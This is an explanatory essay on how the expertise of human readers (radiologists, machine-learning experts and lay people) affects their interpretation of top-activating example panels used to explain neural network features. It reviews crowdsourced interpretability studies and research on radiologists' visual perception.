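# How expertise shapes the reading of top-activating examples as explanations of neural network features

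## What a top-activating exemplar explanation is, and who reads it

A neural network turns an input, such as a scan, into an output, such as a diagnosis, through many layers of arithmetic. Researchers who want to know what one part of a network responds to often start by finding the inputs that make it respond most strongly. They show these inputs to a person and ask what the inputs have in common. The person's answer serves as the explanation. This method needs no labels and works on any network whose internal numbers researchers can record, but it depends on the judgment of the person who looks at the inputs.

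A *feature* here means a single neuron, channel or learned direction in a network. A researcher can compute its *activation*, a number that measures how strongly it responds to a given input. An *exemplar* is a real input that activates the feature strongly. A *panel* is the set of exemplars that one person, the *reader*, sees, along with any *contrast images*, which activate the feature weakly.

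### How researchers make a panel

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues described a method that several later experiments reused. They took Inception V1, an image-recognition network, and 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled everyday images. They cropped every photograph to the same size and ran it through the network. Each channel in the network produces a grid of numbers, one for each region of the image, so they averaged the grid to get one activation per photograph. Then they ranked the photographs by activation. The fullest version of the panel had nine exemplars from the top of the ranking and nine contrast images from the bottom.

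Each step involves a choice. Averaging over the whole image gives a faint response everywhere the same weight as a strong response in one corner, which matters if the thing of interest is small. Researchers also differ in how far down the ranking they go. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, drew their nine exemplars at random from the top 150 images, and some methods are not limited to the top of the ranking.

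Suppose a hospital applies this method to a network that reads chest X-rays. It runs 50,000 X-rays through the network, records one feature's activation for each, and prints the nine with the highest activations. All nine show a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung that appears as a white area low in the chest. All nine also show a drainage tube.

The feature is invented, but the pairing is realistic because doctors use such tubes to drain the fluid. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) lists the words that mattered most to simple text classifiers predicting X-ray labels. For pleural effusion, "thoracentesis" (draining the fluid through a needle) ranked second and "tube" eighth. "Tube" also ranked high for three other lung conditions, so the word is probably a sign of severe illness in general as well as of chest drains.

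### From nine images to a rule

The reader has seen only nine of 50,000 X-rays, all from the top of the feature's activation range, and must infer a rule that covers the rest. At least four rules fit these nine equally well, and their predictions differ only for X-rays the reader has not seen.

| New X-ray | Rule: fluid | Rule: tube | Rule: fluid and tube together | Rule: either one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
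| Fluid and tube | strong | strong | strong | strong |
| Fluid, no tube | strong | weak | weak | strong |
| Tube, no fluid | weak | strong | weak | strong |
| Neither | weak | weak | weak | weak |

The last row shows a problem with the usual kind of contrast image. X-rays from the bottom of the ranking may well show clear lungs and no tube, and all four rules predict a weak response to those. Contrast images narrow the choice only when they show fluid or a tube, but not both. Other rules are also possible. Patients with drains are often too ill to stand, so the feature might respond to something about X-rays taken in bed.

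How much nine tubes out of nine should make the reader suspect the tube depends on how common tubes are among X-rays with fluid, which the panel doesn't show. Suppose the feature responds to fluid and tubes make no difference to it. If half of the fluid X-rays in the collection show a tube, all nine images would show one about once in 500 tries (0.5⁹ ≈ 0.002), so the reader has good reason to suspect the tube. If nine in ten show a tube, this would happen 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39) and is very weak evidence. The relevant share is probably higher among the top-ranked images than in the whole collection, because doctors tend to drain large effusions, which might also activate the feature most. A radiologist may have a sense of how often fluid and drains occur together on a ward, but not necessarily in this dataset.

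Checking the explanation against the same nine images does not show whether other inputs that fit it also activate the feature. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that many human studies check explanations this way, by having raters score how well a description matches the top inputs. Such a score measures only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that the description fits. "Fluid", "tube" and "chest X-ray" would all get full marks on the nine X-rays.

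Real features have misled researchers in the same way. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, searched the vision model DINOv2 for a feature that responds to Brazil and found one that was active on their pictures of Brazilian scenes. Its top exemplars in ImageNet were lamps. The exemplars showed that a rule drawn from a few hand-picked pictures was wrong, but a few exemplars can suggest a wrong rule just as easily.

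### Neurons, learned features and synthetic images

Early researchers made panels for single neurons or channels, and some of those panels had no obvious common theme. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. The standard explanation became *superposition*, the idea that when a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, it spreads them over overlapping combinations of neurons.

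A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo the overlap. It is a second, smaller model that learns to rewrite the network's activations as a few active features out of many. In the version Stevens and colleagues use, the network's activations at one point form a list of numbers x, and the autoencoder computes

f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

where W, b and c are learned numbers and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Each entry of f(x) is the activation of one feature. A second learned table V rebuilds the original list as Vf(x) + b. Training penalizes both the error in the rebuilt list and the total size of the entries in f(x), which pushes most entries to zero. The hope is that each remaining entry has one meaning. Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, trained a variant of this on a chest X-ray model, so the invented fluid-and-tube feature has real relatives.

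Researchers are again disputing whether neurons needed replacing. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that flaws in the network's design and weak tools for studying it, rather than superposition, explain the muddled neurons of Inception V1. A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons in language models add to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, whereas most earlier work had examined what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One of their neurons adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A reader who saw only the texts that activate this neuron could easily conclude that it mixes unrelated concepts.

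Expertise matters when a panel looks incoherent, because the feature may mix unrelated things, or it may have a single theme that the reader lacks the knowledge to see. A pathologist could recognize one disease in nine tissue slides that look unrelated to a lay reader.

An alternative to exemplars is the *feature visualization*, a synthetic image. A computer starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step to increase the unit's activation. *Feature Visualization* argues for this method using an ambiguity like the one in the X-ray panel. The exemplars for one unit suggest baseballs, but the unit might respond only to the stripes of the stitching. Real photographs contain both, so they leave the question open, but a computed image can in principle contain only what drives the activation. In practice, computing the image without constraints produces noisy, unrecognizable patterns,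 and the constraints that make it look natural can bring back the misleading correlations. Borowski and colleagues found that real photographs were a better guide for human readers, so exemplars are the main subject here.

### Three kinds of reader

A *domain expert* has training in the subject of the inputs, as a radiologist does for chest X-rays. A *machine-learning expert* knows how networks work and fail, but may never have read an X-ray. A *lay reader* has neither kind of training. A few people have both, and researchers who recruit them cannot easily tell which kind of training accounts for the results.

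Until somebody shows the nine X-rays to all three readers, we can only guess how their readings would differ. The radiologist would recognize the fluid and the drain at once, and might suspect the drain or pass over it as a normal part of treatment. The machine-learning expert, used to networks that rely on accidental cues, might focus on the tube and miss the fluid. The lay reader might see a white haze and a line.

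In studies of explanations, "expert" usually means an expert in machine learning. Borowski and colleagues counted as experts people who knew or had worked with convolutional neural networks, the family to which Inception V1 belongs. They believed they were the first to compare expert and lay performance in evaluating an explanation method, and they described exemplars to the lay participants as the "favorite images" of a "computer program". In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants had to spot the odd image out in groups that were supposed to share a concept. The experts were machine-learning researchers, developers and engineers who had answered an announcement at the authors' own laboratory or company. In *Semantic Regexes* (2025), 24 "AI experts" interpreted language-model features. All of them worked with such models and were staff of the same organization.

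Readers therefore need to check what "expert" means in each study and what the images show. Nearly every adult is a domain expert on photographs of dogs and baseballs. An experiment that compares machine-learning experts with lay people on such photographs varies knowledge of networks while holding knowledge of the subject roughly constant. Its result cannot establish whether a radiologist and a lay person would read a panel of X-rays the same way.

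### Naming, predicting and judging

Readers can do three different things with a panel, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Readers can *name* the feature by writing down what the exemplars share. *VITAL* (2025) tested a newer kind of feature visualization on 58 people. Participants rated how well an image fits a given word and, separately, described an image in their own words. Supplying the word gives away much of the answer, so free description is a harder test and closer to real use.

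Readers can *predict* a feature's activation on new inputs. In the most common version, a forced-choice test, the reader sees a panel and picks which of two new images also activates the feature; guessing is right 50% of the time. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants named a feature from five top images, then made finer-grained predictions, rating its activation as low, medium or high in each of 16 patches on ten more images, half top images and half random. Participants took 25 minutes on average to complete two features, which helps explain why such studies stay small.

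People can pass a prediction test without understanding the feature. In the 2024 study by Colin and colleagues, some trials were easier to solve by seeing that the feature had nothing to do with monkeys than by working out what it did respond to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, measured the size of this effect by replacing the exemplars in a forced-choice test with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the feature, and keeping the contrast images. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another.

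Their main experiments therefore dropped the forced choice. Participants either described the feature in words or clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image. Naming and pointing scores were positively correlated across six models, which is a small sample. However, participants were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, the model on which they pointed least accurately.

Finally, readers can *judge* whether the model is safe to rely on. A panel isn't enough for this, because it shows what activates a feature but not how the network uses it. Stevens and colleagues use exemplars to form a hypothesis, then test it by suppressing the feature and checking whether the output changes. For the X-ray network, this would show whether the feature affects the diagnosis of fluid. Somebody must still decide whether that is acceptable. A tube detector is fine for reporting medical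 devices, but a network that uses it to diagnose fluid may miss patients who haven't been treated yet, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. Recognizing this problem takes some knowledge of how hospitals work, even if a lay reader could predict the feature's activations from the haze and the line.

The central question is whether domain experts, machine-learning experts and lay people read the same panel differently, and on which of these tasks. Few studies directly compare domain experts and lay people on feature panels. The two studies by Colin and colleagues recruited about 900 people in total, but used a general online platform and everyday images. In medicine, which has such experts, some researchers have used models to name the features instead. Abdulaal and colleagues had a language model write each feature's description from the radiology reports that accompanied its top images.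 In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), a vision-language model named the features and a second copy of it checked the names. Most claims about how radiologists and lay people would read a panel differently are therefore inferences from other tasks.

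## Lay readers and machine-learning experts on everyday images

Borowski and colleagues made the most direct comparison of machine-learning experts and lay people on feature panels, using photographs of ordinary things. They tested 23 people, found no significant difference between the two groups, and suggested that later studies could recruit lay people instead of experts. Later studies did so, with hundreds and then thousands of online workers, and in 2024 some of the same researchers replaced the human readers with software. Much of this work relies on the original 23-person comparison.

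### The forced-choice test

In the full version of the test, the two new photographs appear between the nine exemplars and the nine contrast images. The reader clicks a number from 1 to 3 beside the photograph they think strongly activates the feature, which records both their choice and their confidence. Readers have no time limit, and the screen shows the correct photograph after each answer.

To measure how well people could do under the best conditions, Borowski and colleagues took the two new photographs from opposite ends of the feature's ranking. This meant participants could answer by elimination. A few said in interviews that if one new photograph plainly belonged with the contrast images, the other had to be the answer. The monkey trials in the 2024 study by Colin and colleagues allowed a similar shortcut.

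In Experiment I, ten machine-learning experts took the test on 45 channels of Inception V1. They chose correctly 92% of the time with real exemplars, 82% with feature visualizations, and close to the chance rate of 50% with neither. On trials they got right, the experts answered about 3.7 seconds faster with real exemplars than with feature visualizations, and they chose the highest confidence rating much more often. Borowski and colleagues had included the real exemplars only as a baseline for evaluating the feature visualizations.

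Researchers still measure explanations by this kind of gap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines an explanation's utility as the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it. By that definition, real exemplars had a utility of about 40 percentage points in Experiment I.

Scores varied a good deal between channels. The easy channels had exemplars with clear object parts or shapes, while those of the hard channels were diverse or shared only a small detail such as an eye. For one channel, four of the ten experts chose correctly with photographs and nine of ten did with synthetic images, so the overall advantage of photographs does not hold for every channel. Borowski and colleagues admitted that they were often surprised when participants found the right image, and that they could not say how the participants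 had done it.

### Experts and lay readers on the same panels

Experiment II tested 13 lay people and ten experts. Most of the experts knew feature visualization as well as convolutional neural networks (CNNs). The lay participants heard a simpler explanation, which described a program's "favorite" and "non-favorite" images. Both groups saw the same photographs, and each person completed 160 main trials.

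Borowski and colleagues also varied the number of exemplars and contrast images in the panel. With one exemplar and no contrast image, participants chose correctly 73% of the time for real photographs and 64% for synthetic images. With nine exemplars and nine contrast images, the figures were 91% and 72%. Adding exemplars helped, and so did adding contrast images, especially when the panel showed real photographs. Three participants said the contrast images were important to their decisions.

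Borowski and colleagues had expected the experts to do better, but the gap between the groups was not significant (F(1,21) = 0.6, p = .44). If experts and lay people in general performed equally well, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 44% of the time. Both groups did better with real photographs, and the size of this advantage did not differ significantly between them (p = .53).

Among the experts, computational neuroscientists scored about the same as computer-vision and machine-learning researchers, even though the neuroscientists might have had an advantage because their field uses similar images to study the brains of monkeys and rodents. Scores also showed no steady trend with experience of feature visualization, although some of these subgroups contained only one person.

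The result applies only to knowledge of neural networks, since every participant was already practiced at seeing everyday photographs. Participants said they relied on colors, edges, repeated patterns, line orientation and small objects, which people can use without knowing how a network works.

The lay readers also became less naive during the trials, and they stressed that the feedback after each one had helped them learn new strategies. Someone who reads panels for an audit would not normally get 160 practice questions with answers, so the result may not hold for lay people who see a panel for the first time.

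### What a comparison of 23 people can rule out

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a sizable one. A confidence interval shows how large that difference could be.

As an illustration, suppose that people within each group differ in their overall accuracy with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. This is an assumption, but the error bars for Experiment I imply a spread of about 3 points with real exemplars and 6 with synthetic images, so it is in a plausible range. The standard error of the difference between 13 lay readers and ten experts is then

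6 × √(1/13 + 1/10) ≈ 2.5 points.

The 95% interval extends about 2.1 standard errors, or roughly 5 points, in each direction. On the same assumption, an F of 0.6 corresponds to an observed gap of about 2 points. If the experts were ahead, the interval would run from about 3 points in favor of the lay readers to about 7 in favor of the experts. A true advantage of 7 points would matter, since the gap between real and synthetic images in Experiment I was only 10.

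In the same paper, Borowski and colleagues compared channels hand-picked for looking interpretable with channels drawn at random. The difference was not significant with real exemplars (p = .59) or synthetic images (p = .18), but it was significant when they analyzed both kinds of image together (p = .035). They concluded that hand-picking might have a small effect. The two separate tests therefore did not establish that the hand-picked and random channels were equal.

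To support a claim that the two groups are equal, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then test enough people for the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall within that margin. If scores in each group have a standard deviation of 6 points, a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2 points requires about 70 people per group.

High scores also make differences harder to see. When the average is 91%, experts have little room to score higher, and a given gain in skill adds fewer percentage points than it would at 70%. This is one reason psychologists often convert accuracy into a measure of sensitivity. Experiment II suggests that knowledge of CNNs made no large difference on an easy matching task with familiar images.

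### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues cited this result as one reason for moving to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They first checked that the original finding held there, in a test described in the appendix. 260 workers took a short version of the forced-choice test. The half who saw real exemplars scored 84%, and the half who saw synthetic images scored 65%.

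Real photographs again produced the higher score, but both scores were well below the 92% and 82% that experts reached in the laboratory. The comparison doesn't show that lack of expertise caused the drop, because the channels, the amount of practice and the supervision also differed.

The main experiment used a harder question. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering part of the image. They placed one patch where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Workers saw a panel and picked the copy that the machine would still "favor". For example, if a channel responds to dogs' eyes, covering the eyes should reduce the activation more than covering the tail.

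Fifty workers took part in each condition. For comparison, the two first authors answered all the questions themselves and served as the experts.

| Panel | Crowd workers | The two authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real exemplars | 67% | 73% |
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| A mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
| Real exemplars, blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| No panel | 60% | 62% |

Exemplars added only 7 points for the crowd workers, compared with about 40 for the experts in the original test. People who could match a photograph to the exemplars often could not tell which part of a photograph mattered. In the X-ray example, a reader could recognize another X-ray with fluid and a tube without knowing whether the feature responds to the fluid or the tube.

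The authors did better than the crowd in every row, and their largest lead was 6 points, with real exemplars. This lead hardly measures machine-learning expertise, because there were only two of them, they had designed the task, and they saw the same images repeatedly across conditions. Zimmermann and colleagues more sensibly treated these scores as an upper limit on human performance, though even these readers got more than a quarter of the questions wrong.

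Workers who saw no panel still scored 60%, although they had no information about the channel. They may have guessed that a network responds to whatever stands out in a photograph. The researchers tested several such rules. Always choosing the copy that left the most prominent object visible gave 63%, and so did choosing the copy whose patch covered the plainer area. A program that predicts where people look gave 61%. Always choosing the copy with the center uncovered gave 49%, no better than chance. A reader who ignored the exemplars and followed a simple rule could come within 4 points of the crowd workers who used them.

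Agreement between readers supports this interpretation. Zimmermann and colleagues measured it with *kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of workers who saw real exemplars had an average kappa of 0.33. Pairs who saw no panel had 0.28, so most of the agreement could have come from shared habits of looking at photographs rather than from the panel. Pairs who saw synthetic images had only 0.14, although accuracy was the same.

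### Larger crowds, then software

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel applied the original test to nine networks. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. With real exemplars, accuracy was around 80% for every network. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), even though it was the oldest in the comparison.

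These lay readers were a selected group who had completed at least 2,000 tasks on the website with an approval rate of 99% or more. They also had to pass practice trials and correctly answer at least four of five obvious check questions. The researchers excluded 57,310 answers, about 10,600 of them only because the worker had taken part before. The rest, roughly a third of all answers, failed some quality check. The results therefore describe attentive, experienced online workers, who may read panels more carefully than the average member of the public.

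The task's wording had also changed, and the question no longer mentioned a computer program. It asked only which image in the center "matches the Right References better". Zimmermann and colleagues chose this phrasing so that workers would not need to know what the task was about. A question that doesn't mention a network gives readers little reason to use what they know about networks, so experts would have even less chance to differ from lay readers.

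They also made the test harder for two of the networks by keeping the same exemplars but choosing the new photographs from less extreme points in the ranking. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where a photograph still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the collection does. With synthetic images, it fell close to chance. Units that were easy in the original test did not reliably stay easy. Readers had learned what the extreme cases looked like, which told them much less about the rest of the feature's range. The study had no expert group, so it can't show whether experts and lay people would still score alike on the harder questions, which leave more room for a difference.

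Testing people was expensive. By the authors' estimate, covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), therefore replaced the reader with a program called the Machine Interpretability Score. It uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. For each new photograph q, the program computes

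d(q) = (average similarity to the exemplars) − (average similarity to the contrast images).

It then compares the strongly activating photograph, q⁺, with the weakly activating one, q⁻:

p = σ(k × [d(q⁺) − d(q⁻)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and k is a constant the researchers set using a small share of the human results. Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.50 to the exemplars and 0.30 to the contrast images, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.40. Then d is 0.20 for q⁺ and −0.05 for q⁻. Because q⁺ fits the exemplars better, p is above one half. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such trials.

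Across individual units, this score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. Because each human figure came from only 30 answers, the researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82. They then used the program to pick the untested units in two networks that it predicted would be easiest and hardest, and gave them to 236 new crowd workers. The workers found the first group easy and the second hard.

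The program only compares how images look, without using any hypothesis about what a feature means. Its success suggests that people can also do much of the forced-choice test by matching overall appearance. That would explain why experts had no clear advantage in Experiment II. This is an inference, because a program can predict which units people find hard even if people use a different method.

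An earlier version gives some reason for caution. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) had a program use an older similarity measure to choose the photograph that most resembled any single exemplar. Its choices matched people's reasonably well for a network's early layers, which tend to respond to simple patterns such as stripes, and less well for later layers, which tend to respond to objects. People may rely more on knowing what they are looking at when the feature is more abstract, but the poorer match could equally be due to the similarity measure.

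Zimmermann and colleagues later scored the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate image classifiers tend to have lower-scoring units. A unit counts as interpretable here if its images are easy to match by appearance, as estimated by a program trained on ordinary people's sense of similarity and checked against crowd workers on everyday photographs. The program would probably give a low score to a feature whose theme only a pathologist could recognize.

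### A survey in which the two groups differed

One survey did find a large gap between experts and lay people, but on a different task. *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning* (Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) presents RLPO, a method that adjusts an image generator until it produces pictures of a "concept" that pushes a network toward a certain answer, such as "zebra". Many of these pictures look little like the object itself. The researchers surveyed people to find out whether they would have thought of such concepts on their own.

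They showed 50 people ten images each. Each image appeared beside two possible concepts, one drawn from real images of the same class by an older method and one generated by RLPO. Participants could choose one, both or neither as concepts that a network could have learned to use. By the researchers' own measure, the two concepts mattered about equally to the network.

| Share of answers that selected the concept | "Laymen" | "Experts" |
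| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept from real images | 93% | 90% |
| Concept generated by RLPO | 8% | 35% |

The paper reports these results for 260 lay answers and 240 expert answers. Each person gave ten answers, so there were 26 lay people and 24 experts. However, the expert percentages are exact fractions of 220, so two experts' answers may be missing. The 26-point gap is still hard to explain by chance. Even if people's scores within each group had a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% interval for the gap would be about plus or minus 17 points.

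It is less clear what the gap measures. The "experts" were computer science graduates who were familiar with explainability and had a working knowledge of AI, so their expertise was again in machine learning. Taparia and colleagues told participants that there was "no one correct answer", yet they counted every concept left unselected as a miss. Every concept in the survey was one the network used, so a participant who selected everything would have had a perfect score. The experts may have recognized what networks respond to, or they may have been more willing to believe that a network would use something strange.

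The survey also lacked the examples of what activated the network and the feedback that make the forced-choice test easy, so participants had to rely on their expectations about how networks behave. One would expect training in machine learning to matter more for this. If the same holds for medical panels, a machine-learning expert might match X-rays to a panel no better than a lay person but be quicker to suspect the drainage tube, though neither study tested this.

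Even with their training, the experts did not expect every concept that the network used. In a separate exercise, Taparia and colleagues showed 19 machine-learning engineers several concepts for "zebra" and asked which ones the network used, without saying that it used all of them. Every engineer chose the stripes, some chose the mud, and most missed the concept that matched the background behind the animal.

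## How radiologists see images differently from novices

The people in the photograph experiments had all spent a lifetime looking at dogs, zebras and furniture. Radiologists have comparable practice with images that most people rarely see, so comparing them with novices gives some idea of what subject knowledge adds. Psychologists have made such comparisons for about fifty years, but they usually ask participants whether a single image shows disease. Someone reading a panel has to work out what nine images share, so the results apply to panels only by inference.

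### A first impression, then a closer look

Human vision is sharp only at the center of gaze, which falls on a small part of the eye called the fovea. An X-ray covers a much larger area, so a reader has to keep deciding where to look next. The best-known account of how experts decide is the *holistic model*, which Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and colleagues developed. Sheridan and Reingold (2017), in *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception*, compared its versions. The main steps are these:

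1. When the image appears, the expert takes in the whole of it at once, mostly with peripheral vision.
2. The expert compares this impression with a *schema*, a stored sense of how normal and diseased images of this kind look.
3. A mismatch draws the expert's eyes to the place where it occurs.
4. The expert inspects that place with sharp vision and decides whether it is a real abnormality.

The expert repeats these steps until satisfied, and scans the image for anything the first impression missed. A healthy lung ends in a sharp, dark corner low in the chest. In the earlier example of fluid around the lung, a radiologist who expects that corner should quickly notice that a white area has replaced it. A novice doesn't know to expect the corner and has to search the X-ray piece by piece.

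Many researchers use *gist* for the global impression that a viewer forms within a fraction of a second, before inspecting details. They disagree about whether this impression is complete when inspection begins. In Swensson's model, the expert filters the image once and then examines the suspicious places. In Kundel's model, the impression keeps developing while the eyes move.

### What experts see in a fraction of a second

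Researchers isolate the first impression by flashing an image too briefly for the eyes to move to an abnormality. In an early experiment by Kundel and Nodine, radiologists who saw chest films for 200 milliseconds detected about 70% of the abnormalities.

A detection rate can mislead, because a reader who called every film abnormal would detect all the disease. Researchers therefore use a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which takes false alarms into account:

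d′ = z(share of abnormal films called abnormal) − z(share of normal films called abnormal)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. A reader who marks 70% of abnormal films and 30% of normal films as abnormal has a d′ of about 1.

In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021) give a d′ for Kundel and Nodine's experiment of 1.0 for the 200-millisecond glimpse and 2.5 for free viewing. On the usual assumptions, these values correspond to 76% and 96% correct in a forced choice between a normal and an abnormal film. The radiologists learned a lot from a glimpse, but they needed more time to judge the films well.

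Raat and colleagues showed mammograms to 27 radiologists and 23 psychology undergraduates, either for half a second or for as long as the viewer wanted. They asked for a first impression in both cases. The radiologists did better than chance, while the students did not differ significantly from chance even with unlimited time.

The students' ratings did follow a pattern, however. Some of the mammograms came from women who developed cancer two or three years later, and the students rated these as more normal than mammograms from healthy women. The researchers found that they had accidentally chosen women with less dense breasts for this group. The students had probably treated dense, complicated tissue as a sign of disease. Although this habit misled them about cancer, it would have given them the right answer on a panel for a feature that responds to dense tissue.

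Radiologists can sometimes sense an abnormality when no lesion is visible. Raat and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which radiologists viewed mammograms of a healthy breast when the other breast had cancer, and scored above chance, with a d′ of about 0.6. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) tested 23 radiologists on mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. These radiologists also performed above chance.

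This impression seems to depend on fine texture. When researchers kept only the fine detail in mammograms, radiologists' d′ was 0.96, close to the 1.06 they scored on unaltered images. With only the coarse structure, their d′ fell to 0.26. Shrinking nine mammograms to thumbnails to fit in a panel could therefore remove much of what an expert would use.

A single expert's glimpse is also unreliable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (2023), 39 radiologists saw each mammogram for half a second on two occasions. The median kappa between a radiologist's two sets of answers was 0.48. Kappa between different radiologists was 0.11, barely above chance.

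### Turning the X-ray upside down

People are much worse at recognizing faces upside down, and psychologists often take this as evidence that people normally see a face as a whole rather than feature by feature. In *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effect when radiologists view X-rays. They tested 16 radiologists, who had each examined more than 10,000 X-rays, and 18 final-year medical students. Participants saw chest X-rays for 200 or 500 milliseconds, half of them upside down, and said whether each was abnormal.

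The radiologists did better with upright X-rays than with upside-down ones, but beat chance on both. The extra 300 milliseconds improved their performance only on upright images, where their d′ reached about 1.5. Bilalić and colleagues think the extra time allowed a few more glances, each of which refined the overall impression.

The students were guessing in every condition, so inversion could not make them any worse. The lack of an inversion effect among them is therefore weak evidence about how they see X-rays.

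In a second experiment, a small star first marked the place where a nodule, a small round spot in the lung, might appear. Participants only had to judge that one location. The students now also did better than chance, and the radiologists' lead in d′ shrank from about 1 to about 0.6. Inversion made no difference to either group.

Bilalić and colleagues concluded that experts use holistic processing for whole X-rays but much less for isolated lesions. This fits the results, but a round nodule also looks much the same upside down. They acknowledged that a more complex abnormality, such as pneumonia, might have produced an inversion effect even with a marker. For panels, the second experiment suggests that pointing to the relevant part of an image would help novices partly catch up with experts.

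### Where experts look and what they ignore

Eye-tracking studies test another prediction of the holistic model, that experts should reach a lesion sooner because their first impression guides their eyes. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) describes a study by Kundel and colleagues in which readers looked directly at 67% of the cancers in mammograms within the first second. Sheridan and Reingold found that in most studies, experts first fixated on an abnormality sooner than novices did. One exception, by Donovan and Litchfield, found only a non-significant trend, perhaps because it had few participants and subtler lesions.

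Experts also look directly at only a small part of an image, about 15–20% on average according to one estimate that Sheridan and Reingold cite. On the holistic model, they can skip the rest because they have already taken it in through peripheral vision. Another possible explanation is Haider and Frensch's *information-reduction hypothesis*, which holds that people who practice a task learn which information is irrelevant and stop attending to it.

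The two explanations are compatible, and both predict an efficient search, but they have different implications for panels. An expert who has checked the edge of an X-ray with peripheral vision might notice something odd there, while one who has learned that the edge never matters might miss it.

van Montfort, Kok and colleagues (2020), in *Expertise development in volumetric image interpretation of radiology residents*, looked for signs of both. They analyzed how 648 Dutch trainees scrolled through CT scans, which consist of many image slices, in exams over about five years. Long sweeps through more than half the slices served as a measure of forming an overall impression. These took up about 20% of the time at the start of training and fell by roughly one percentage point a year. Time on the slices that mattered for the question rose from an average of 43% in the first half-year of training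 to 52% in the last.

Both trends went in the expected direction, but neither measure predicted whether a trainee got the diagnosis right. Similarly, Waite and colleagues describe a study in which technicians with more than ten years' experience checking X-ray quality moved their eyes much as senior radiologists did, yet diagnosed less accurately than trainee radiologists. An audit that certified its readers by their eye movements could therefore pass people who do not understand what they are seeing.

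In *The Effect of Experience on Visual Search Patterns in Retinal Imaging Analysis* (2025), the more experienced clinicians looked at a larger share of the image, so experts do not always look at less.

What experts detect is better evidence that they learn what to ignore. Waite and colleagues cite a study in which experts were more sensitive to nodules, which can be cancer, than to bullae, which are air pockets that matter less medically. Novices tend to look at whatever stands out, such as the heart, even when the task is to find nodules in the lungs. The crowd workers who judged partly covered photographs may have had a similar habit.

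### Memory for abnormal films

Memory experiments also indicate what experts take from an image. In *The Influence of Expertise on X-Ray Image Processing*, Myles-Worsley, Johnston and Simons (1988) showed faces and chest films to people with four levels of radiological experience, then tested which ones they recognized. All groups remembered faces well. Memory for abnormal films improved with experience, until the most experienced radiologists remembered them about as well as faces, but memory for normal films got worse with experience and fell to chance.

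The decline suggests that radiologists had learned to notice signs of disease and ignore differences between healthy chests. A novice who doesn't know which differences matter may remember an odd rib or an unusual outline.

Later work supports the advantage for abnormal images but not necessarily the decline for normal ones. *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory* (2024) describes a study by Schill and colleagues in which radiologists remembered mammograms better overall than novices did, and abnormal ones better than normal ones. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023) describes another experiment, in which people saw 72 mammograms for three seconds each. Radiologists then recognized them with a d′ of 0.86, against 0.36 for the general population.

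Abnormal images may be easier to remember just because they are distinctive. Expertise still matters, since a faint lesion is distinctive only to someone who can see it.

### A narrow skill

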